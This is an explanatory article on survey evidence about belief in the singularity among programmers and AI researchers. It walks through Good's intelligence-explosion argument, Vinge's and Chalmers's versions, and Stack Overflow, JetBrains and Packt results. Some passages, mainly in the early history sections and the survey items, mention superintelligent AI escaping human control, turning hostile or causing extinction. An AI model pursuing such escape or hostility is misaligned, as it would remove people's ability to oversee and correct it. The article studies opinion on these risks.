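# How common concern about superintelligent AI is among programmers, compared with AI researchers

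## What the surveys mean by the singularity, and how they measure belief in it

The singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human intelligence and, in most versions of the idea, goes on improving itself beyond human prediction or control. The idea came from a statistician and a science-fiction writer, and survey organisers have since asked two groups about it. These are programmers, who write software for a living, and AI researchers, who publish research on AI. Comparing the two groups takes care, because a question about whether such an event is possible measures something different from a question about whether it is the worst danger of AI.

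### From the intelligence explosion to the singularity

The reasoning goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

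Good meant this as more than a warning, since the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he left open whether the explosion would lead to utopia or extermination. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument as a series of premises in *The Singularity* (2010). The premises are that AI will reach human level, that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon afterwards, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. Chalmers describes superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise applies only if nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the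 machines.

Most of the dispute concerns the move to superintelligence. This move depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. When considering objections, Chalmers describes a case in which a 10% gain leads to only 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains keep halving, the machines never get more than about 21% above their starting point. They would be somewhat more intelligent than people, but no explosion would occur. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has a ceiling, or because more intelligent systems need not be better designers.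 The arithmetic also assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, which many people dispute.

By Chalmers's account, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article. His essay for a NASA symposium ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), helped to spread it. In the essay, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Besides AI, he described three other possible routes. Computer networks and their users might together "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

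Good saw such a machine as a last invention, but Vinge denied that it would be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge thought human extinction was one possible result. Vinge also allowed that the singularity might never happen, for instance if single neurons turned out to compute far more than most people believed. But Vinge argued that if it could happen, it would, because the military and economic advantage of each advance is too great for any government to hold back.

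Writers have since used the word more loosely. Chalmers finds that some mean only that technological change is speeding up, with unpredictable consequences, while others mean Good's intelligence explosion. A few use it in a nearly mathematical sense, for a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. For example, AI designers might run on the chips they design and double the chips' speed after every two years of their own working time. The first doubling would take two calendar years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The laws of physics would stop this well short of infinity. Survey organisers sometimes use "the singularity" to mean only that AI surpasses human intelligence, without any claim about what happens next.

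### AGI, superintelligence and an explosion are separate claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, but surveys set different thresholds for it. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The research group AI Impacts uses the same term in its own surveys, but its definition requires unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so one respondent could consistently give dates decades apart for the two definitions.

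Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It could arise through an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI.

A person can accept one of these ideas and reject another. Someone who expects AGI may think that human-level ability is close to the limit of what anyone can build. Someone else may expect superintelligence to arrive after a century of ordinary research, with no explosion. A person can even believe in an explosion that does not start from AGI. Chalmers points out that the argument for an explosion works for any capacity that amplifies itself, and gives programming ability as an example. A system might keep getting better at writing its successors while remaining poor at much else.

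Müller and Bostrom did separate these claims in their poll of experts. They asked the experts to assume that HLMI already existed and to estimate the chance of superintelligence, meaning machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimate was 10% within two years of HLMI and 75% within thirty.

### Four attitudes, and a programmer who holds some of them

The claim that programmers "believe in the singularity" could mean that they think superintelligence is possible, expect it by some date, worry about it, or rank it above other worries.

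People can think human-level AI is possible without expecting it soon. In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at better than even, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. People who expect superintelligence do not necessarily fear it, since some look forward to cures for diseases and an end to poverty. People can also worry about superintelligence without being confident it will arrive, because a small chance of a very bad outcome may be enough to concern them. AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a respondent may call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or for both reasons, and that the answers do not show which.

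In one of the earliest polls, in the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence and, separately, how great the risk was that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom report that about half of those who answered the risk question thought the risk was negligible, and most of the others thought it was substantial.

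Imagine a programmer, Maya, who writes payment software and has read a little about AI. Her answers might look like this:

| What the survey asks | Maya's answer |
|---|---|
| Could AI ever become far more intelligent than people? | Yes |
| Will that happen by 2040? | Probably not |
| Does the prospect worry you? | Yes, a little; there is perhaps a 5% chance of catastrophe |
| Is it the danger of AI that worries you most? | No; algorithms that decide who gets a loan worry me more |

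Maya's views are consistent. But an organiser who asks only whether the singularity is possible will count her as a believer, while one who asks only for the greatest danger will leave her out, even though she is worried.

### Forced choices, agreement scales and probabilities

A forced-choice question makes the respondent pick one option from a list. Stack Overflow's 2018 question about the singularity was a forced choice among four aspects of AI, according to the trade site ADTmag (2018). Answers to such a question rank the options but do not measure belief in any of them. If a quarter of programmers pick the singularity as the greatest danger, the share who worry about it could be far above a quarter, because some people who worry about it picked something else. The share could also be lower, because someone with no worries still has to pick an option.

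An agreement scale avoids that problem. Respondents rate each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so Maya could register both of her worries. But someone who agrees that AI "could" threaten humanity may think the chance is 1% or 90%. Some people also tend to answer "agree", "true" or "yes" whatever the statement is, a habit called acquiescence bias. Political scientists found in *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* that this habit can distort estimates of how many people hold a belief.

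Respondents to probability questions give a number, most famously p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These answers are more precise, but the summary of them depends heavily on the method. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 20%, mostly because of the person who answered 82%. It would also be correct to report that 40% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. The median is the best guide to a typical respondent, while the mean also reflects how high the most worried respondents' estimates are.

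The same thing happens with dates. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none in the past, so extreme answers could only make the mean later. The calculation left out the 4% who answered "never".

Wording alone can change survey answers, which survey researchers call a framing effect. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers in how many years HLMI would reach a given probability, and asked others how probable it would be after a given number of years. Both wordings should logically produce the same forecast, but the 50% point was 17 years away with one and 34 years away with the other. Single words can matter too. Müller and Bostrom left "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" out of their questionnaire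 because respondents would associate those terms with particular groups and opinions.

### Who counts as a programmer or an AI researcher

Here, "programmer", "developer" and "software engineer" all mean anyone who writes software for a living. An AI engineer is a programmer who builds products on existing AI models, such as a customer-service assistant that runs on another company's language model. An AI researcher is someone who publishes research on AI or machine learning, though each survey organiser defines the group differently. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first AI Impacts survey, which went out in 2016 to people who had published at either of two machine-learning conferences in 2015. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues.

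Programmers and AI researchers are overlapping groups. Of the researchers who answered in 2016, 82% worked in universities and 21% in industry, so a few evidently did both, and someone who publishes papers at a company may well spend most days writing code. The developer survey run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, lets respondents tick "data scientist or machine learning specialist" and "educator or academic researcher" among their jobs, and the median respondent ticks two. A survey of programmers therefore includes some AI specialists, and possibly some people whom AI Impacts would also invite. It is unclear how many, because job titles don't show who publishes.

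Organisers can at least write to AI researchers by name, because published papers list their authors, but most do not reply. This can cause non-response bias, the error that arises when the people who answer differ from those who do not. The poll by Müller and Bostrom shows how this could happen. Of the people invited from two conferences on AGI, 65% answered, against 10% of the members of a Greek AI association. The conference-goers therefore made up a fifth of those invited but more than two-fifths of those who answered. They gave a median probability of 90% that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of HLMI, against 50% among the leading AI authors in the same poll.

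Grace and colleagues, who had a response rate of 21%, looked for such a bias by comparing respondents with a random sample of researchers who had not replied. The two groups differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin. This is somewhat reassuring, but researchers with similar careers can still disagree about superintelligence, and those with strong views may be more likely to respond.

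Nobody has a comparable list of the world's programmers, so organisers usually post an open invitation on a website or mailing list. The result is an opt-in survey, in which the sample is whoever sees the invitation and chooses to answer. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* put the same questions to American adults through three opt-in sources and three randomly recruited panels, and found that the average error of the opt-in samples was about twice as large. Collecting more answers doesn't fix this, because if the invitation reaches one kind of programmer more than another, a hundred thousand replies will be skewed in the same way as a thousand.

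## Stack Overflow's 2018 question about the singularity

Stack Overflow's developer survey of January 2018 is the largest survey of programmers to use the word "singularity". It had 101,592 participants from 183 countries, according to *Stack Overflow Developer Survey* (Ramel, 2018), an article for the trade site ADTmag. AI was a new topic that year, and one question asked which aspect of it was the most dangerous. About 28% of those who answered picked AI surpassing human intelligence. Several news sites misread the results, and the 28% is weaker evidence of belief in the singularity than it looks.

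### Who answered, and what they were choosing between

Stack Overflow recruited respondents for its opt-in survey mainly through its own channels, such as banner ads, email lists, blog posts and Twitter, so frequent visitors to the site were most likely to see the invitation. Our World in Data gives the same warning about later editions of the survey. About 21% of respondents lived in the United States and 14% in India, according to HyperionDev (2018), a coding school. Students and hobbyists could also take part, so the results do not describe only professional programmers.

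The survey took about 30 minutes, and many people did not finish it. In *Public Data Release of Stack Overflow's 2018 Developer Survey*, Silge (2018) counts 98,855 usable responses, of which 67,441 were complete. Stack Overflow (2018) excluded roughly 20,000 more because they contained too few answers or only personal details. The four AI questions fill columns 94 to 97 of the dataset's 129, after long blocks about jobs, programming languages and advertising. If the columns follow the order of the questionnaire, many respondents had probably left before reaching them. Packt, a publisher of programming books, reports that more than 69,000 people answered one of the AI questions. The singularity question therefore probably had around 70,000 respondents, and 28% of them is a little under 20,000.

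Respondents chose the most dangerous aspect of AI from four options and, in a companion question, the most exciting one. The table uses the wording of the options that ActiveState, a software company, found in the dataset. The percentages come from Computer Weekly's *Coders feel responsible for impact of artificial intelligence on society* and Dice's *Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Scare Developers*, except for the two fairness figures, which are 100% minus the total for the other three options.

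| Aspect of AI | Most dangerous | Most exciting |
|---|---|---|
| "Algorithms making important decisions" | 28.6% | 23.5% |
| "Artificial intelligence surpassing human intelligence ('the singularity')" | 28.0% | 23.3% |
| "Evolving definitions of 'fairness' in algorithmic versus human decisions" | 23.6% | 12.4% |
| "Increasing automation of jobs" | 19.8% | 40.8% |

Respondents agreed more about what was exciting than about what was dangerous. Job automation led the choices for most exciting aspect by 17 points, while less than 9 points separated the most and least chosen dangers. Stack Overflow's *The 2018 Developer Survey Results are Live* (2018) describes developers as optimistic about AI but not in agreement about its dangers. When another question asked for their overall view, nearly 73% were more excited about AI's possibilities than worried about its dangers, 19% were more worried than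 excited, and about 8% had not thought much about it.

The singularity option mentions AI surpassing human intelligence, but not self-improvement, loss of control, any date or any particular harm. Someone could pick it without accepting, or even having heard of, Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

### What the 28% can and cannot support

If respondents had picked at random, each of the four options would have got about 25%. The singularity got 3 points more. In a sample of around 70,000, chance alone would rarely move a figure by even half a point, so the respondents as a group did lean slightly towards the singularity. But this doesn't show how many of them had a real opinion.

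Some respondents presumably had no view and picked an option at random to get to the next question. Their picks would spread evenly over the four options. The least popular option, job automation, received 19.8%, so random picks could account for at most 19.8 points of the singularity's 28%. On this reasoning, between 8% and 28% of respondents deliberately chose the singularity. The true figure is probably well above the minimum, because reaching the minimum would require almost four-fifths of respondents to have answered at random.

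That range covers only people who put the singularity first. Among the other 72%, the answers don't distinguish programmers who think the singularity is impossible but still had to choose a danger from programmers like Maya, who worry about superintelligence but worry more about something else.

The options also overlap. A person who fears that superintelligent machines will take control of governments might tick "Algorithms making important decisions". Someone who fears an AI that surpasses people at everything might tick the option about job automation, because such an AI would automate jobs too. Some respondents who worry about superintelligence may therefore be counted under other options.

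On the other hand, many of those who picked the singularity as the most dangerous aspect of AI cannot have been very frightened of AI as a whole. Only 19% of respondents were more worried than excited about AI, while 28% picked the singularity. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 9 of those 28 points, or about three in ten of the people who picked the singularity, came from respondents who were mostly excited or had not thought about the subject. Some of them may also have picked the singularity as the most exciting aspect, since respondents could choose the same aspect for both.

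Respondents' written comments suggest the same thing. Stack Overflow's analysts found "not much serious worry about Skynet", the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Dice and Computer Weekly both report that many developers wrote instead about bias in automated decisions and about systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. This is an impression of the comments, not a count, and people who write comments may differ from those who only tick a box. Still, if more than a quarter of respondents had been seriously afraid of hostile machines, more of that fear would probably have appeared in the comments.

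### Differences between kinds of developer

Designers and mobile developers were the groups most likely to choose the singularity, according to Ramel. The technology site Ars Technica reported in *Developers love trendy new languages but earn more with functional programming* that data scientists and machine-learning specialists were 1.5 times as likely to choose fairness as the singularity. Respondents as a whole chose the singularity more often than fairness, by a ratio of 28 to about 24.

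The percentages behind the ratio can only be estimated roughly. If the specialists chose the other two options as often as everyone else did, about 31% of them picked fairness and 21% picked the singularity. The singularity's share would then be about 7 points lower among specialists than among everyone else. The assumption may be wrong, and the real gap could be larger or smaller.

This part of the survey bears most directly on how programmers compare with AI researchers, but it doesn't show that people who know more about AI worry less about the singularity. Ars Technica came close to claiming that it does when it described the specialists as the developers who "actually know what they're talking about". Someone who builds models that score job applicants or borrowers may rank fairness first because they run into problems with it at work, and still worry about superintelligence as much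 as a mobile developer does. Many data scientists also do no research on AI, and skill at fitting models to a company's sales data does not make someone an authority on whether superintelligence is possible.

In the public dataset, ActiveState found that 25% of women were more worried than excited about AI, compared with 18% of men. Women are underrepresented in Stack Overflow's samples, but correcting for this would change the overall 2018 result only slightly. If women's share of the sample rose from 10% to 20%, the proportion of respondents who were more worried than excited would rise from 18.7% to 19.4%. In the 2019 edition, for which Stack Overflow published a check, women were 11% of American respondents, while official statistics suggested that they made up about 20% of the country's software developers.

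In ActiveState's breakdown by field of study, graduates in natural science and engineering most often chose algorithms making important decisions, while social science graduates most often chose fairness. The post's closing summary roughly reverses these findings, attributing the worry about bias to science graduates, so the breakdown deserves little weight.

Researchers can't adjust the sample in the same way for traits that Stack Overflow did not measure. For example, people who enjoy reading about technology may visit the site more often, get further through a half-hour questionnaire and feel more hopeful about AI. If so, the sample would be more optimistic about AI than programmers in general, and there is no official statistic on this trait to adjust it against.

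### How news sites misread the results

Most of the errors in the press came from treating a choice between dangers as a rating of each one. Tech Monitor reported that over 80% of respondents considered job automation the least significant danger of AI, but the survey didn't ask them to name the least significant danger. The figure includes everyone except the 19.8% who picked job automation as the most dangerous aspect. Many of those who picked something else may have considered job automation a close second.

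The 19.8% also turned up as a measure of fear of AI in general. Dice's *Software Engineers Really Excited About Artificial Intelligence, ML* (2018) stated that this share of developers felt AI was "dangerous", and pointed out that almost the same share had shown no interest in AI in a survey by the cloud company DigitalOcean. The match is a coincidence. The 19.8% had picked one danger out of four, and the share who were mostly worried about AI came from a different question. (That share happened to be 19%, which makes the mistake harder to notice.)

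Reporters also mixed up groups of respondents. Ramel wrote that most respondents worried more about fairness than about the singularity, although the same article correctly ranked the singularity above fairness. Ramel had probably applied the finding about data scientists to everyone. Tech Monitor reported the figure of 1.5 for data scientists but compared fairness with job automation instead of the singularity. Computer Weekly wrote that 72% of all "100,000 coders" were mostly excited, though perhaps 30,000 of them never answered the question.

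When programmers in early 2018 had to name one danger of AI, 28% named the singularity. That was about as many as named algorithms making important decisions and noticeably more than named the loss of jobs, a respectable result for an idea that many people associate with science fiction. Ars Technica called it "remarkable" that 28% of developers were concerned about AI surpassing human intelligence. But the survey did not ask who was concerned, and a result 3 points above random picking is not remarkable in itself.

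### Packt's question about AGI

Packt launched a survey of developers in August 2018. Its *Survey reveals how artificial intelligence is impacting developers across the tech landscape* reports that 47% of the 2,869 respondents believed AGI would be a reality within 30 years.

The 47% figure comes closer to measuring belief than Stack Overflow's 28% does. A programmer who thought human-level AI impossible did not have to be counted in the 47%, whereas Stack Overflow required the same programmer to choose a danger. There is also no 25% baseline to subtract, because respondents were not choosing between AGI and three other answers.

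But Packt measured belief in AGI, and a person can expect AGI without expecting superintelligence. Packt's announcement also doesn't define AGI. Some respondents may have pictured a machine that could do any job, and others a computer that could hold a sensible conversation on any subject. The first group would give later dates, so the 47% may combine forecasts of different events.

The figure also doesn't measure how confident respondents were. Someone who thought AGI by 2048 was slightly more likely than not would count the same as someone who was certain of it. The remaining 53% could include people who expected AGI in 2060, thought it would never come or had no idea.

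Packt's respondents were not obviously afraid of what they expected, and three-quarters thought automation would be good for their careers. One African American developer was concerned about bias in criminal sentencing and the risk that people would accept it because an algorithm had produced it. In Stack Overflow's survey, that answer would have fit the options about fairness or algorithms making decisions, regardless of what the developer thought about AGI.

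The sample is another reason for caution. The 47% would be accurate to within about 2 points if Packt had drawn its 2,869 developers at random, but Packt sells programming books and courses, and it announced the results alongside a $10 sale. Of the respondents, 69% were not yet using AI tools in their daily work, but 75% planned to learn some AI software within a year. They seem particularly interested in learning about AI, and may have been more ready than other programmers to believe in its future. SmartData Collective's *Developers outlook on artificial intelligence* describes them more broadly as technology professionals, so some may not have written software for a living.

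The two numbers therefore don't mean that 47% of programmers expected the singularity while 28% feared it. The same person could belong to both groups, to one or to neither. A programmer who expected AGI by 2040 and looked forward to it might have told Stack Overflow that unfair algorithms were the greatest danger. Another who thought AGI was a century away might still have picked the singularity because it would be the worst thing on the list if it happened.

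### No later edition to compare it with

Stack Overflow does not appear to have asked about the singularity again. In 2019 it asked a much more general question about the future, whether people born today would have a better life than their parents. Among American respondents, 61% said yes, the same share that the polling company Gallup had found among Americans in general the year before.

AI became a regular subject of the survey in 2023, by which time Stack Overflow's interest had moved to the tools programmers were using. From 2023 to 2025, the company asked whether they used AI in their development process, and in 2026 it changed the wording to include AI agents. Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) also covers trust in the tools' output and whether respondents saw AI as a threat to their current jobs.

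The closest successor to the 2018 question is a list of ethical issues in the 2024 survey, from which respondents could choose as many as they liked. The most common choices were misinformation (79%), missing or incorrect attribution of sources (65%) and biased results (50%). The other options were imitating a person's likeness, energy demand and the replacement of jobs. The list did not include superintelligence or loss of control over AI, so programmers could not record a concern about either.

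The option about jobs came last in both years, but 20% of respondents chose it in 2018 and 34% in 2024. This does not prove that programmers had become more worried about jobs, because an option usually gets more ticks when people can choose more than one, as they could in 2024. If Stack Overflow had let people tick every danger that concerned them in 2018, the singularity would probably have scored well above 28%.

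The 2018 result is thus a single measurement, taken almost five years before ChatGPT appeared. Stack Overflow's own surveys cannot show whether programmers now rank the singularity higher or lower among the dangers of AI than they did then.

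## JetBrains's 2023 question about hostile AGI, and surveys on being replaced

JetBrains, a company that makes software for programmers, first included AI in its annual developer survey in 2023. One item asked how much respondents agreed with the statement "I am worried that AGI (artificial general intelligence) will be hostile to humans". JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* chapter reports that 19% agreed, 37% neither agreed nor disagreed and 43% disagreed. Stack Overflow's 28% came from a forced choice, so the lower figure here doesn't show that worry had fallen since 2018.

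### Who the 19% were

More than 35,000 people responded to the survey. JetBrains kept 26,348 of the responses after removing suspicious ones, such as questionnaires filled in too fast, according to JetBrains' *Methodology* (2023). But the statement about AGI was in an extra section for people who chose to continue after the main questionnaire, and JetBrains did not publish how many people did so with the results. Finding that number would require counting the answers in the raw data, which the company released with JetBrains' *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2023* (2023).

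The 19% thus comes from an unknown share of the 26,348 respondents, but even with only 2,000 answers, chance would rarely move the figure by more than about two points. Self-selection is probably a bigger problem. People who finish a long questionnaire and then volunteer for further questions about AI are probably more interested in AI than the average programmer, which could make them more enthusiastic, more worried or both.

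JetBrains recruited respondents through social media advertisements, referrals and its own channels. To try to correct for the resulting bias, it weighted the answers to match its estimates of how many developers each country has, then adjusted for employment, programming languages and use of its own products. It did not adjust for interest in AI. The company also warns that its customers may have been more willing than others to complete the survey.

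### What disagreement could mean

The statement combines an expectation that AGI will exist with a fear that it will be hostile, so programmers could disagree with it for different reasons. One might think AGI is impossible. Another might expect it within ten years and look forward to it. A third might expect AGI to be dangerous without being hostile, much as a combine harvester kills field mice without the farmer wishing them harm. A fourth might fear only what governments would do with it. All four could be among the 43%, although only the second clearly has a favourable view of AGI.

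Agreement is ambiguous too. Maya, who put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5%, could agree because she is a little worried, or disagree because she doesn't think AGI *will* be hostile. The published results have only three categories, so they don't distinguish mild worry from severe worry. Acquiescence bias may also have raised the 19% somewhat.

Some of the 37% who gave a neutral answer probably meant that they did not know, rather than that they had mixed feelings. Between 30% and 40% of respondents also gave a neutral answer to each of the five other statements about AI in the same list. One of these was a factual statement, that their company's policy limited the use of cloud-based AI tools, and 35% gave a neutral answer to it.

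Less than a fifth of JetBrains's respondents were worried about hostile AGI, and the company concluded that they "appear to have a positive view of AGI". The worry was the least common attitude on the list, well behind security concerns about AI services (59%) and ethical concerns (42%). But fewer than half of respondents rejected it, and 31% of those who took a side were worried. The survey also included no statement that AGI would be good for people, so respondents could express a positive view only by rejecting a negative one.

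Another result from the survey gives a further reason for doubt. Only 13% agreed that "AI will fully write code instead of developers", while 27% were neutral and 61% disagreed. An AI that matched humans across most intellectual work would be able to program, so some of the 61% presumably did not expect AGI at all. If the same people answered both questions, at least 4% of them were unworried about hostile AGI and also disagreed that AI would fully write code. That share could be as high as 43%, which would be everyone who was unworried.

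But some of the 61% may have been expressing a preference. When JetBrains asked respondents to imagine an AI assistant that performed as well as a human, 54% said they would still write code themselves and 17% said they would delegate it. Since 82% enjoyed writing code, a programmer could expect AGI and still picture people programming.

More respondents worried about hostile AGI (19%) than agreed that AI would fully write code. At least 6 of those 19 percentage points, or about a third of the worried, came from people who did not agree that AI would take over coding. People can worry about something without predicting that it will happen, so many of the 19% may have had a risk in mind without expecting AGI.

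Respondents who rejected the worry about hostile AGI outnumbered those who shared it by more than two to one, which supports only a narrower version of JetBrains's interpretation.

### No later figure for hostile AGI

JetBrains does not appear to have published a result for this statement again. In its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report 2024*, JetBrains wrote that fear of AI seemed to be diminishing, because only 11% of organisations completely prohibited cloud-based AI tools from other companies. Employers may ban such tools to keep their code private, so the lack of bans is weak evidence about whether programmers fear AGI.

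The following year, the front page of JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report 2025* (2025) advertised "predictions on AGI" but gave no figures for them. In the AI chapter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), JetBrains writes that developers' fears "center on losing control". In context, this means control over their own work, though the phrase could be mistaken for a worry about superintelligence. The five leading concerns in JetBrains' *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2025* (2025) were the uneven quality of AI-generated code, the tools' limited understanding of complex code, privacy and security, damage to developers' own skills, and the tools' lack of context.

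The 2026 survey had 28,945 respondents. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the findings in *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), which covers AI tools, creativity and the time developers spend checking AI's work, but not hostile AGI. The statement may still be in the raw data, since JetBrains asks several hundred questions a year and publishes only the highlights. Until someone finds a repeat, the 19% is a single measurement, like Stack Overflow's 28%.

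### Fear of being replaced, from 2016 to 2026

Organisations that survey programmers have asked much more often about jobs. In 2016 the market research company Evans Data polled 550 developers, and 29.1% feared that AI would replace their development efforts, according to Dice's *Why Some Software Developers Fear A.I*. Fewer feared that the platform they worked on would become obsolete (23%) or never catch on (14%). These percentages suggest that developers had to name their single greatest fear. If so, the 29.1% does not measure how many expected to be replaced. Dice nevertheless wrote that nearly a third of developers felt AI would eventually take their jobs.

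Evans Data also found that over three-quarters of the developers thought robots and AI would be a great benefit to mankind, while a little over 60% thought they could be a disaster, so at least 35% must have held both views. The 60% is very high for 2016, but these developers only had to think a disaster was possible, and it need not have involved superintelligence. The company's chief executive, Janel Garvin, described the danger as "cataclysmic changes culturally and economically", which could include mass unemployment.

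Stack Overflow has asked developers more directly whether they believe AI is a threat to their current job. Stack Overflow (2025) reports that 12% said yes in the 2024 survey and 15% did a year later, when 21% were unsure and 64% said no. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17% were concerned in 2026 that AI might replace them.

The 2026 figure may come from a differently worded question, so this apparent slow, steady rise may not reflect a change in opinion. The sample also shrank by more than half, from about 65,000 in 2024 to 30,903 in 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026). If programmers who now ask chatbots their questions have stopped visiting Stack Overflow, the remaining respondents may be warier of AI than those in 2024, without anyone having changed their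 mind.

JetBrains found a much sharper change. The share of developers who believed that AI would eventually take over coding completely and replace human developers rose from 8% in 2024 to nearly a quarter in 2026, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変”* (2026). Forecasters had expected a smaller increase. Their estimate was 17.8% in *What percentage of developers in 2026 will believe that AI will eventually*, a question with 143 participants on the prediction site Metaculus.

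| Year | Survey | What respondents feared or believed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Evans Data | AI would replace their development efforts | 29% |
| 2023 | JetBrains | AI will fully write code instead of developers | 13% |
| 2024 | JetBrains, via ITmedia | AI will eventually replace human developers completely | 8% |
| 2024 | Stack Overflow | AI is a threat to their current job | 12% |
| 2025 | Stack Overflow | AI is a threat to their current job | 15% |
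| 2026 | Stack Overflow, via TechRadar | AI may replace them | 17% |
| 2026 | JetBrains, via ITmedia | AI will eventually replace human developers completely | Nearly 25% |

The rows don't form one trend because the questions differed. In 2016, 29% of respondents expressed a fear, while the 13% in 2023 were making a prediction. The further drop to 8% in 2024 may be due to a change in wording. The 2024 question described a more drastic outcome than the 2023 one, since AI could write all the code while people still decided what to build.

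The JetBrains figures for 2024 and 2026 are the most comparable pair, and the rise between them is too large to dismiss. Belief in full replacement reached 37% among developers who often used coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks with little supervision. Developers who rarely or never used them were far more sceptical, ITmedia reports. Seeing an agent complete a day's tasks may persuade developers that it will eventually do all their work. But those who already believed this may have been the first to adopt agents, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

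### Why fear for a job is not belief in superintelligence

AI can cost programmers their jobs while remaining far less capable than they are. Suppose a team of ten programmers adopts a tool that makes each of them 25% more productive. Eight people can now do the same work, and the employer may dismiss the other two. The tool need not be able to do any programmer's whole job, let alone improve itself. (The employer may instead ask for more software and keep all ten, which is why some programmers expect AI to increase demand for their work.)

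Programmers seem to make this distinction themselves. In 2023, 60% of JetBrains' respondents agreed that AI coding tools would radically change the software job market, but only 13% thought AI would fully write the code. So at least 47% expected radical change without expecting AI to fully write the code.

Many of their complaints also concern tools that already exist. ITPro's *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology* reports on a survey by Adaptavist, a software company, of 1,000 developers in five countries. Nearly half said AI was making software development a less attractive career, and they mentioned fewer chances to learn by doing and more time spent checking AI's output. Among mid-career developers, 44% would remove AI from the workplace if they could. A programmer could hold all these views and still think AI will never get much better. WIRED's *How Software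 Engineers Actually Use AI* (2025) surveyed 730 coders about how and how often they used chatbots at work, so it too is evidence about present tools.

Programmers can also expect superintelligence without fearing for their jobs. One who expects it in 2050 and plans to retire in 2035 can truthfully tell Stack Overflow that AI is no threat to their current job. Another may expect superintelligence to kill everyone and consider unemployment minor by comparison. Counting people who fear for their jobs would therefore include many who don't expect superintelligence and leave out some who do.

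JetBrains' question about full replacement is more informative than Stack Overflow's question about current jobs, because it concerns what AI will eventually be able to do. Anyone who expects AI to match humans at most intellectual work has strong reason to expect it to program without help. Yet the answers are hard to reconcile with forecasts of AGI. In Packt's 2018 survey, 47% of developers expected AGI within 30 years, while in 2023 only 13% of JetBrains' respondents thought AI would fully write code. But the samples differ, Packt didn't define AGI, and some of JetBrains' respondents may have been thinking only of the next few years.

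### Programming as a step towards an intelligence explosion

Fear of losing a job is poor evidence of belief in superintelligence, but full automation of programming would matter for whether superintelligence arrives. Good's argument requires machines that can design better machines. AI systems are software, and researchers write code to train them, test them and run experiments on them. An AI that could do all this programming could do part of the research that improves AI.

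Programming would still be only part of AI research. Suppose AI researchers spend half their time programming and the other half deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI did all the programming instantly and nothing else changed, research would go twice as fast. It could not go any faster until AI also sped up the other half. A doubling would be a major change, but an intelligence explosion requires research to keep accelerating. Fast programming might help by letting researchers try many more ideas, but a shortage of chips for experiments would hold research back.

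A programmer can thus believe in full replacement but reject the intelligence explosion, for instance because they think good research ideas are harder to automate than code. The nearly 25% who expected full replacement in 2026 accept one important step in the argument, but the number who accept the later steps is unknown.

By late 2026, AI was already writing much of developers' code. Between May and July, JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers what share of the code they had produced at work in the previous month came entirely from AI agents. The average was about 47%, according to ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* (2026). Developers wrote about 38% themselves with AI assistance and 27% without any. (The averages total more than 100% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains used the midpoints.) About a fifth wrote no code without AI, and about as many had agents generate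 more than 80% of their code.

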